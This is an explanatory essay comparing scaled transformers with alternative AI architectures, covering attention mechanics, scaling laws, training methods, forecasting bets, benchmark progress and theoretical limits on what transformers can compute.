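# Alternative AI architectures versus scaled transformers: the case for and against a paradigm shift

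## What is a scaled transformer, and what would count as a paradigm shift?

A transformer is a neural network in which each position in a sequence draws information from other positions using an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it at Google as a better way to translate between languages. Nearly all leading AI systems now descend from it. In late 2025, *Beyond Standard LLMs* (Raschka) still classed the largest and most capable open-weight language models (those whose internals anyone can download) as transformers descended from the original, along with proprietary systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. "Scaled" means that developers have since increased the number of adjustable values in the network (its weights), the amount of training text and the computation by many orders of magnitude, while leaving the basic design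 mostly unchanged.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether this route leads to general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Some expect more scale and steady refinement to be enough. Others think something essential is missing, and propose changes ranging from substitutes for attention that need less computation to systems that learn from the results of their own actions. The dispute also matters for safety, because models that learn from human text may start with some grasp of human values, which a different design might lose. Some of the disagreement is about terms, since people on all sides use "new architecture" and "new paradigm" loosely.

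### From text to a next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the input into tokens and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers that the network learned in training. The base version of the original 2017 transformer used vectors of 512 numbers. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model also adds information about each token's position.

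The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the 2017 design and far more today. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small "feed-forward" network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they received, so the layer adjusts the vector rather than replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 37,000 in the English–German translator), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

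The original transformer had an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Most current language models keep only the decoder, in which a mask prevents each position from using information from later ones. The mask makes training efficient because each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, so a single pass over a 1,000-token passage yields about 1,000 predictions that the training software can score at once.

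Inside an attention layer, the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values as the rows of K and V, the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, a number that serves as a relevance score. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the multiplication by V takes the corresponding weighted average of the values. The division by √d is there for the sake of training: Vaswani and colleagues suspected that long vectors produce large dot products, which push softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish and learning slows.

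Suppose d is 64, so that √d is 8, and one query has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with three keys. Dividing by √d gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of what this position receives comes from the first token. A real layer runs several of these operations in parallel (eight in the original 2017 transformer), each with its own learned matrices, because a single weighted average would blur together different kinds of information.

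### Why the cost is quadratic

With n tokens there are n queries and n keys, so QKᵀ has n² entries. Each attention operation therefore requires a million scores for a text of 1,000 tokens and ten billion for a text of 100,000 tokens, so a text 100 times as long takes 10,000 times as much work. The decoder's mask rules out about half of the pairs, but the number remaining still grows quadratically. The rest of the layer handles each position separately, so its computation grows only in proportion to n.

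In 2017, the amount of computation attention requires did not look like much of a problem. "Attention Is All You Need" compared an attention layer, whose computation grows as n²·d, with a recurrent layer, whose computation grows as n·d². Here n is the number of tokens and d is the length of the vector representing each token. Recurrent networks, the older design, process tokens one after another and update a running state. Attention needs less computation than recurrence when n is smaller than d, as it is for a sentence of a few dozen tokens and vectors of length 512. At the text lengths people now want, attention needs more. Qwen3-Next, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has a native context window of 262,000 tokens, according to Raschka, and achieves this partly by replacing most of its attention layers.

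Attention requires computation that grows quadratically with sequence length, but it can process a sequence in parallel. A recurrent layer needs n steps in order to process n tokens, whereas attention handles all positions in a constant number of steps, which suits graphics processors well. Attention also passes information between any two tokens in one step, however far apart they are. The larger translation model of 2017 set a single-model record for English–French translation after training for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors.

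When a trained model generates text, software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so each new token requires only one new row of comparisons. But the stored data grows with every token, and each row is longer than the last, so the total work over a long answer still grows quadratically with its length.

### The modern recipe

People use "scaled transformers" to mean both an architecture and a sequence of training stages, which draw on different sources.

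Pretraining comes first and uses by far the broadest data, mostly text that people wrote. The model predicts each next token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The training software adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Laboratories plan these runs with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate the penalty to model size, data and computation.

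Post-training usually begins with more imitation. Developers collect good answers from people, or increasingly from other models, and train the model on them with the same next-token penalty. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is blurry. Dasigi, Groeneveld and colleagues, who built the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid at the Allen Institute for AI, list separate code for pretraining, "mid-training", a long-context phase and two kinds of fine-tuning, one for reasoning and one for following instructions.

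Reinforcement learning trains the model with rewards instead of imitation. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and the update makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. In the version that made chatbots usable, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the score. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a program to score answers, by running the code against tests or checking the proof. One common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each against the group's average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the tokens in those two become more likely and the tokens in the other six less likely. People still supply the problems and the checkers, but they don't have to write solutions for the model to copy.

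Chain of thought and tool use mainly change how a model is run, although reinforcement learning has made models much better at both. A fixed stack of layers performs a fixed number of sequential operations for each token. When the model writes out intermediate steps, each step becomes input for the next pass, so a hard problem can get more computation than an easy one. With tools, the model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes into the context window. The weights don't change during any of this, so whatever the model works out in one session is unavailable in the next unless somebody saves the text or trains the model on it.

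"Next-token predictor" only partly describes a current system. It still outputs next-token probabilities, but those were shaped partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores whole answers by whether they work. An argument against pure text prediction therefore does not automatically apply to a model trained with RLVR.

### Three kinds of change

Proposals to move beyond scaled transformers change a component of the network, its training objective, the way the system learns, or some combination of these. The way a system learns here means where its experience comes from and whether its weights keep changing while it is in use.

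Attention is the component that most people want to replace, and the main candidates are state-space models, which compress the past into a state of fixed size. There are good reasons to see this as the shallowest kind of change. Most of the parameters and computation in a large transformer are in the feed-forward networks, which state-space models either reuse or leave alone (Interconnects, *State-space LLMs*, 2023). The learned weights also transfer to some degree. *The Mamba in the Llama* (Wang, Paliotta and colleagues, 2024) converted large pretrained transformers into models built on Mamba, a state-space design, by reusing the matrices from the attention layers, with only the computing resources of a university lab. This suggests that the two designs are fairly similar.

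The counterargument, also made in Interconnects, is that a different architecture brings different scaling laws, running costs and learnable tasks, even with identical data. That seems right, but it concerns how much a given budget can achieve. Tri Dao, one of Mamba's two creators, made a similar point in an interview for the same newsletter, saying that architecture shifts the scaling curve while data remains the biggest factor behind the best models.

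Changing the training objective can leave the network almost unchanged. Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in over several rounds. LLaDA, which Raschka describes, uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 without the mask that blocks attention to later positions. It is trained to restore hidden tokens, whereas Llama was trained to predict the next token. The joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) goes further and predicts abstract representations of missing or future input, so it doesn't have to reproduce the raw input.

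How a system learns is also separate from its architecture. An agent could learn mainly from its own successes and failures rather than from human text, and keep updating its weights after release, while still using an ordinary transformer.

| Design | Component | Objective | Way of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space model | Fixed-size state in place of attention | Next token, unchanged | Human text, then frozen weights, unchanged |
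| Diffusion language model | Usually a transformer without the mask on later positions | Restore masked or noisy tokens | Unchanged |
| JEPA | Open, often a transformer | Predict abstract representations | Often images or video; weights usually frozen after training |
| Experience-driven agent | Open, can be a transformer | Reward from the results of actions | Own experience; weights keep changing in the fuller proposals |

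"Paradigm shift" here means a change in the objective, the source of experience or the way of learning that goes beyond replacing a component. State-space models alone do not qualify. Diffusion language models technically do, but they are the weakest case in the table because they learn from the same text and end up doing the same job. RLVR changed the objective and part of the source of experience, so one could fairly say that a partial shift has already happened within the scaled-transformer programme. However, models trained with RLVR still start from human text, and their weights are still frozen after training.

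### The Frankle–Rush bet

Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech made a public bet that depends on these distinctions. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" across "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing", and Rush bet against it. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition for a play-money market on the outcome.

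Rush explained his reasons for the bet to Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. An early state-space model called S4 had impressed him, and he wanted to believe that a small academic lab could still invent something radically new. But he also said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He argued that very large training runs make developers conservative, and that hardware makers build for whatever architecture already works, which makes new architectures harder to try. The bet was therefore partly about the sociology of science, and a win for Frankle would not prove that transformers are the best possible design.

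We would learn even less about paradigm shifts from the outcome of the wager between Frankle and Rush, because it concerns only which component the models use. Frankle could still win if a continually learning agent with a transformer inside overturned how AI systems learn, while Rush would win if the leading model were a pure state-space model trained on the same text by the same recipe. Rush framed the issue the same way in a later MLSys talk, *Do we need Attention?*, whose abstract calls the wager "off-hand" and asks whether self-attention is central to the success of these models.

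"Transformer-like" has no agreed definition. When Potts asked whether any model with dot-product attention would make Rush lose the bet, Rush said they would have to figure it out, and that he would need to talk to Frankle about diffusion models made of transformer blocks. A commenter on Manifold reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of many sub-networks, and being told that they count as transformers if the experts are transformers. Another commenter raised hybrid models, which mix attention layers with state-space or similar layers. One trader thought they should count, but neither bettor appears to have ruled on them.

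Whether hybrids count as transformers could well matter. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) states that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks, though its own comparison uses 7-billion-parameter models, far below the frontier. Raschka regards Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with state-space components, and IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 as state-space models with transformer components, though he concedes that all four could go in a single category. Other forecasting questions use incompatible criteria. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* requires multi-head self-attention at the core, a test that many hybrids and a diffusion model like LLaDA would probably pass. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* counts diffusion models and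 any "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components as new.

The more natural reading favours Frankle, because "-like" has to cover something beyond the standard transformer. A model that keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers, along with the usual feed-forward networks, is an obvious candidate. Rush would clearly win if a leading model used no attention.

As of early October 2026, the bet is open, with less than three months to run. The Manifold market stood at 56% for the transformer side in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art…* (2024), a similar question by the users will_aldred and elifland, rose from 72% with 13 forecasters in October 2024 to 98% with 19 in November 2025. The gap is hard to interpret because both crowds are small, and some of Manifold's doubt may be about how the bettors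 will treat hybrids rather than which model will be ahead. One Manifold trader gave up a position against transformers because he expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. But the search has not stopped entirely. In June 2026, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to work on new architectures, according to *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer.

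## Why do the leading laboratories keep scaling transformers?

Predictable returns explain much of why the leading laboratories keep scaling transformers. A laboratory can forecast roughly what it will get by spending more on the current recipe, but not what it will get from a new design. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now at Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". He said this despite thinking that current models lack something fundamental.

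Those who think scaling and steady iteration can reach general intelligence point out that prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and computation, and that abilities tend to improve as error falls. Developers have also often patched the remaining weaknesses by adding something, such as reinforcement learning or tools, while keeping the transformer underneath. On this view, anyone who expects the next weakness to be different needs to explain why. The argument depends mostly on the claim about patching, which is hard to test. If every successful addition counts as "scaling", then scaling will look vindicated almost whatever happens.

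### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty per token when the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The A term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the B term is the extra loss from finite data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

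The formula takes its nickname from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives the predicted loss for a model of that size and for one with ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Training computation is roughly 6ND, so the second model needs about 100 times as much.

| | Published constants (2022) | Corrected constants (2024) |
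|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Error from finite size | 0.083, falling to 0.038 | 0.081, falling to 0.037 |
| Error from finite data | 0.163, falling to 0.086 | 0.075, falling to 0.032 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94, falling to 1.81 | 1.97, falling to 1.89 |

The corrections come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. This was partly because of rounding. Shortening the fitted β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting software had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. One symptom was error bars so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when the team probably had fewer than 500.

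The practical advice held up better than the constants. Hoffmann's team recommended growing the model and the data in equal proportion, and trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. Their faulty fit implied about 70, which contradicted two other methods in the same paper, while the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and also found the advice robust. The predictions for a 700-billion-parameter model are less reliable because that size is far outside the range in the original experiments.

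### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A fall of 0.12 in loss from a hundredfold increase in computation can reflect a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can solve a problem. Suppose that one token in 100 depends on getting a step of reasoning right, and that a better model raises the probability of the correct token there from 0.1 to 0.9. Average loss falls by only 0.022, although the model has gone from usually failing at those steps to usually succeeding. Improvements at each step have a larger effect on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 50 steps in a row about 8% of the time, and at 99% per step it completes them about 60% of the time.

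A fall in loss could just as well come from unimportant tokens, such as boilerplate that a larger model has memorised. The link between loss and ability also depends on architecture. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google and DeepMind trained more than 100 models of ten different designs. The largest model in one family, which used lightweight convolutions in place of attention, had exactly the same pretraining loss as a mid-sized transformer. After further training on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 64.1 and the transformer scored 74.0. Laboratories can therefore use a scaling law for loss to guide a budget, but they need separate tests to establish how loss relates to ability.

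### "The Bitter Lesson" and the incumbent's advantage

The intellectual case for scaling often rests on "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises the essay as claiming that computation has driven progress in AI more reliably than assumptions researchers build in by hand. Sutton drew on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers encoded what people know about the problem, did well for a while, and then lost to general methods of search and learning that could use more computation.

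Transformers fit this pattern well because they contain few built-in assumptions about language and train in parallel on very large numbers of processors. However, the lesson is not specific to attention, and the same argument would apply equally to a different general-purpose learner that made better use of computation.

Such a learner would have to compete with years of accumulated engineering as well as with the transformer itself. Sasha Rush has remarked that hardware makers build for whatever already works, and software shows the same effect. The developers of Mistral Small 3.1 appear to have dropped an attention variant that saves memory. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka speculates that ordinary attention was faster because it could run on more heavily optimised code. Researchers also know more about how to train transformers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress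 in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found very little literature on scaling up LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before the transformer. Working out how best to scale transformers took many years, and they suspect that another architecture could need a similar effort. A new architecture's poor result might therefore reflect poor settings, which is a reason for outsiders to be patient and for a company with a product to ship to keep using transformers.

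Laboratories have kept the transformer and adjusted its parts. Raschka remarks on how similar DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 still are to GPT-2, from 2019. Many of the changes save memory or computation. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because a router selects 8 of a layer's 256 small expert networks, alongside one shared expert that is always active. Google's Gemma 3 restricts five of every six attention layers to the nearest 1,024 tokens, with little measured loss of quality.

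### What happens when other architectures scale

The architecture that performs best in small experiments may not perform best at larger sizes. In tests by Tay and colleagues, the Evolved Transformer, a variant designed by automated search, beat the ordinary transformer on SuperGLUE at the "small" size by 66.2 to 65.3. At the next size up, it lost by 70.5 to 74.0. Performer, a design that approximates attention using computation proportional to text length, improved its pretraining score by only 2.7% between the "base" and "large" sizes, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer was often not the best model at a given size, but it improved most steadily with scale.

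This was good evidence in 2022 for sticking with transformers, but it is now dated because the experiments came before Mamba and the recent hybrids. The experiments also closely followed the training set-up of T5, a transformer, which may have put the other designs at a disadvantage.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the field's progress came from architecture. They measured progress in compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to match an old one. They trained transformers and LSTMs with up to about 29 million parameters, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the move from LSTMs to an early form of transformer. The total gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold by the same estimate, so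 the move accounts for 72% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply. Dividing the computing budget better between model and data, following Chinchilla, adds 3.7-fold, and the smaller improvements they counted add only about 2.6-fold combined.

Those figures depend heavily on the extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, and that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated them to budgets about five orders of magnitude larger. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling slopes by 25% either way, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together still explained most of the progress they could account for. An older analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), reached a very different figure. It credited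 the transformer with a sevenfold gain, or about 20% of nine years of algorithmic progress, but allowed that this could be too low if the transformer made larger runs worthwhile. The direction of the 2025 result seems believable, but the exact share does not deserve much trust.

Advocates of a new architecture can also cite this result. If one change of architecture produced most of the gain, another might do the same, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend more on such changes than on refinements. They add that an innovation that helps at scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment, and few people outside the largest laboratories can afford to run a large one.

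### The record to October 2026

There are three reasonable measures of how far scaled transformers have come. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Growth was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and has since stayed near 15 points a year. No score on the index marks the start of general intelligence, so the index is better for judging how fast models are improving than how close they are to that point.

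METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had scored 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is unclear from this measure whether the trend has since continued, slowed or sped up.

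Scores have risen most dramatically on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a collection of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of it in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI revised the test between the two results, correcting errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reducing Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but the gain is much too large for the revision to explain.

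Benchmark scores may somewhat overstate the models' abilities. Sutskever suggested to Patel that developers, probably unintentionally, draw on well-known tests when they choose what to train on with reinforcement learning. He thought this could help explain why models do so well on hard evaluations but still make elementary mistakes in use. Epoch AI discounts the scores less for this problem, arguing that models do generalise to some extent. Laboratories also disclose little about the internals of their newest closed models, so crediting the 2026 results to the transformer assumes, probably safely, that these models are transformers.

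Even when heavily discounted, the test results count against the prediction that progress from scaling transformers would stall in 2024 or 2025. They are weaker evidence that scaling can reach general intelligence, because a model could get top scores on every existing test and still be unable to learn a new job.

### Which ingredients produced the gains

Until about 2023, larger training runs accounted for most of the improvement in language models. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that, over roughly a decade, the computation used to train these models grew by seven orders of magnitude, while better methods improved efficiency by a little over four. More recently, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, so bigger pretraining is probably not the main cause of those gains.

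Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and longer chains of thought are the obvious candidates to explain the acceleration in the Capabilities Index, which roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch from conventional to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though reasoning models cost much more to run. The estimate combines the effects of RLVR and longer chains of thought, which are hard to separate because RLVR teaches a model to use a long chain of thought, and a long chain of thought is of limited use without that training. Sutskever told Patel that companies now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but he was repeating what he had read on Twitter. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR creates new abilities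 or mostly draws out those a model acquired in pretraining.

In pretraining, better data seems to have mattered more than better models. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes an experiment that crossed public model recipes with public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a training budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were nearly independent. Every recipe was already a transformer, so the result is consistent with the small figure that Gundlach and colleagues found for improvements since 2017.

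The factor of 3.7 is not a reliable measure of what six years of work on models was worth. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, much of that work went into making huge runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a small experiment can't detect this. Careful filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text.

Existing models are another source of training data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. With this method, reproducing a capability that some model already has takes much less computation. It is less clear how much the method helps to improve the most capable models.

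The contribution of tools is the least certain. Gundlach and colleagues leave the software around a model out of their accounts, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* covers only pretraining. A recent benchmark score usually reflects the combined effect of a model, its reinforcement learning, its thinking budget and some supporting software. The evidence of the past two years supports this combination, but offers little support for the claim that pretraining alone would have achieved the same results.

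### Limits of data and money

At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 7 trillion parameters would need 140 trillion tokens, and training budgets grow much faster than the supply of new text. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, frontier models use up to 100 times that ratio, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A forum post introducing the researcher Beren Millidge's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* predicts that data will run out between 2028 and 2031, and that progress will then be slower than people expect.

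Filtering helps somewhat, but most of the text collections in the 2019–2025 comparison are selections from the same web crawl, and nobody can refine a fixed stock indefinitely. Repeating a small, excellent selection dozens of times works worse than using a larger, more ordinary one. The remaining option is synthetic text, which the leading laboratories already use widely. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did not test how well synthetic text works, and calls this a crucial open question.

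RLVR needs checkable tasks instead of more human text. It works best in mathematics and programming, and is much harder to arrange where no program can judge the result. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the broader worry that automating each job would require years of collecting examples of people doing it, and concludes that data shortages would slow rapid progress but not stop it. The data limit looks like a serious problem for pretraining on human text, but a milder one for scaling as a whole.

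Scaling is expensive because, with the formula's published constants, computation must grow 100-fold to halve the part of the loss above the floor, and another 100-fold to halve it again. Computing budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues. At that rate, each halving takes a little over three years, as long as investors keep paying for the growth.

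Supporters reply that better methods and data keep reducing the computation needed for any given ability. Epoch AI guesses that this requirement falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, a range too wide to plan around. The decline may also depend on continued growth in scale, which is itself in doubt. If most efficiency gains appear only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow the improvement of methods too. They also show that the choice of comparison can create an impression of progress. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

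### Has an age of research begun?

Sutskever objects more to the method than to the budget. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tried many ideas, and that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, when one recipe crowded out the rest. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thinks the deeper problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", so they need enormous amounts of practice and still make mistakes that a teenager with far less experience would not.

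In a clarification that The Decoder (2025) reported, he said that scaling current technology would keep delivering improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. The gains since November 2025 are consistent with this, although they suggest that existing methods still had plenty of room for improvement. The periods are also less distinct than their names imply, because he sees the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning as a change from one type of scaling to another, while someone at a large laboratory might call it research.

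The disagreement is over why scaled transformers generalise poorly. If the cause is narrow training tasks, more varied tasks should reduce the problem, and the laboratories can supply them within their current programme. Sutskever thinks the cause is the way these models learn, in which case more tasks will only hide the problem. He runs a company founded on a different technical approach, and the large laboratories have a financial interest in the first explanation, so neither side's confidence is strong evidence.

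### Whose view is mainstream?

Sceptics often cite a survey as evidence that most researchers agree with them. The survey, of 475 people from the community of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, appears in a report by the association's presidential panel (AAAI, 2025). According to Landymore in *Tip the Scales*, 76% said that "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence.

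The wording matters because "current AI approaches" covers more than transformers or language models. Respondents who took the phrase to include reinforcement learning, tools and continued refinement were rejecting the whole programme, while those who took "scaling up" to mean bigger versions of the same models were rejecting something the leading laboratories no longer rely on alone. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists more specific criticisms from the panel, including weak long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously, and the lack of anything like a person's memory for events.

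The sample was also mostly academic, with 67% of respondents affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose their topics, and only slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may come from fewer than 475 people. Most of those who answered the reasoning questions also thought human-level reasoning would need an approach very different from that of the leading laboratories, with 61.8% saying that symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the techniques behind it.

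Most of the survey's respondents, a largely academic group, doubted scaling, so this is not a fringe view. The survey is much weaker evidence of what researchers inside the leading laboratories believe. The respondents also answered before the report was published in March 2025, when the best models had solved less than a tenth of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

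## What do the proofs and tests of transformer limits show?

Part of the case against scaled transformers is mathematical. Theorists have proved that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, a transformer that answers without writing out any steps cannot exactly solve some simple-looking problems once they get long enough. Critics combine such proofs with less formal arguments about accumulating errors and inputs unlike anything in the training data. The proofs are sound, but they apply to current systems much less directly than people often suggest.

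### The one-pass limit

The best-known limit comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which showed that a threshold circuit of constant depth can reproduce anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one pass. The result applies when the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input length n. That is enough precision to point to any position in the text, since 20 bits can distinguish about a million positions.

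A threshold circuit consists of gates that each output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Constant depth means that the longest path through the gates stays the same length as the input grows, although the number of gates may increase as a fixed power of n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve. The proof translates the network into such a circuit piece by piece. The most demanding operation in a layer is attention's weighted average over n positions. Threshold gates can add n numbers in a constant number of stages, so a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed number of stages. The limit is essentially tight. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their vectors may lengthen with the input.

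TC⁰ includes adding up a long list of long numbers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the things a transformer of constant depth can't compute, but this doesn't follow from the circuit bound. The bound therefore doesn't explain any mistakes models make in long sums.

Tracking a long series of swaps probably lies outside TC⁰. With five balls in a row, the instructions might be "swap positions 1 and 3, then swap positions 3 and 5". A ball that starts in position 1 ends up in position 5, but it would end up in position 3 if the swaps were made in the opposite order. Because the order matters, a network can't work out the final arrangement just by counting swaps, as it could work out whether a light is on by counting flips of the switch. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space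 Models*, show that more familiar problems contain this same problem, including following a chess game from the start and end squares of each move.

With five or more objects, this problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹. Most theorists believe TC⁰ circuits can't, but nobody has proved it. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

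The bound also concerns exact answers at every length, so a particular transformer could track 50 swaps perfectly and fail at 500, and a deeper one could get further. Merrill and Sabharwal were clear about this. They also said the restriction might help learning by narrowing the range of functions a network can fit, though they had no evidence for it.

They also speculated that the limit is the price of parallel training, in which case any architecture that trains as efficiently would share it. Common state-space models do share it. Such a model updates its state by the rule

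hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the current input and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous state. This looks like the kind of step-by-step updating that swaps require. But in S4 the matrix A is the same at every step, and in Mamba it is diagonal, and in both cases a TC⁰ circuit can work out all the states at once. Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on a version of the swap problem. Transformers, S4 and Mamba all failed to learn it with a fixed number of layers, while an old-fashioned recurrent network managed with one.

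Some newer designs escape the limit. The Olmo Hybrid team at the Allen Institute for AI lists RWKV-7 and a modified DeltaNet among the models that can track state and still train in parallel, although their fixed-size state limits how much they can recall. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) also treats them as exceptions, since most models of this family are no more expressive than a transformer. Parallel training therefore seems to limit models less than the 2022 speculation implied.

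### What written steps add

The TC⁰ proof explicitly does not cover models that read their own output, as every reasoning model does. To track the five balls, such a model can write down the arrangement after each swap. Each step then depends only on the last arrangement and the next swap, which the model can easily handle in one pass.

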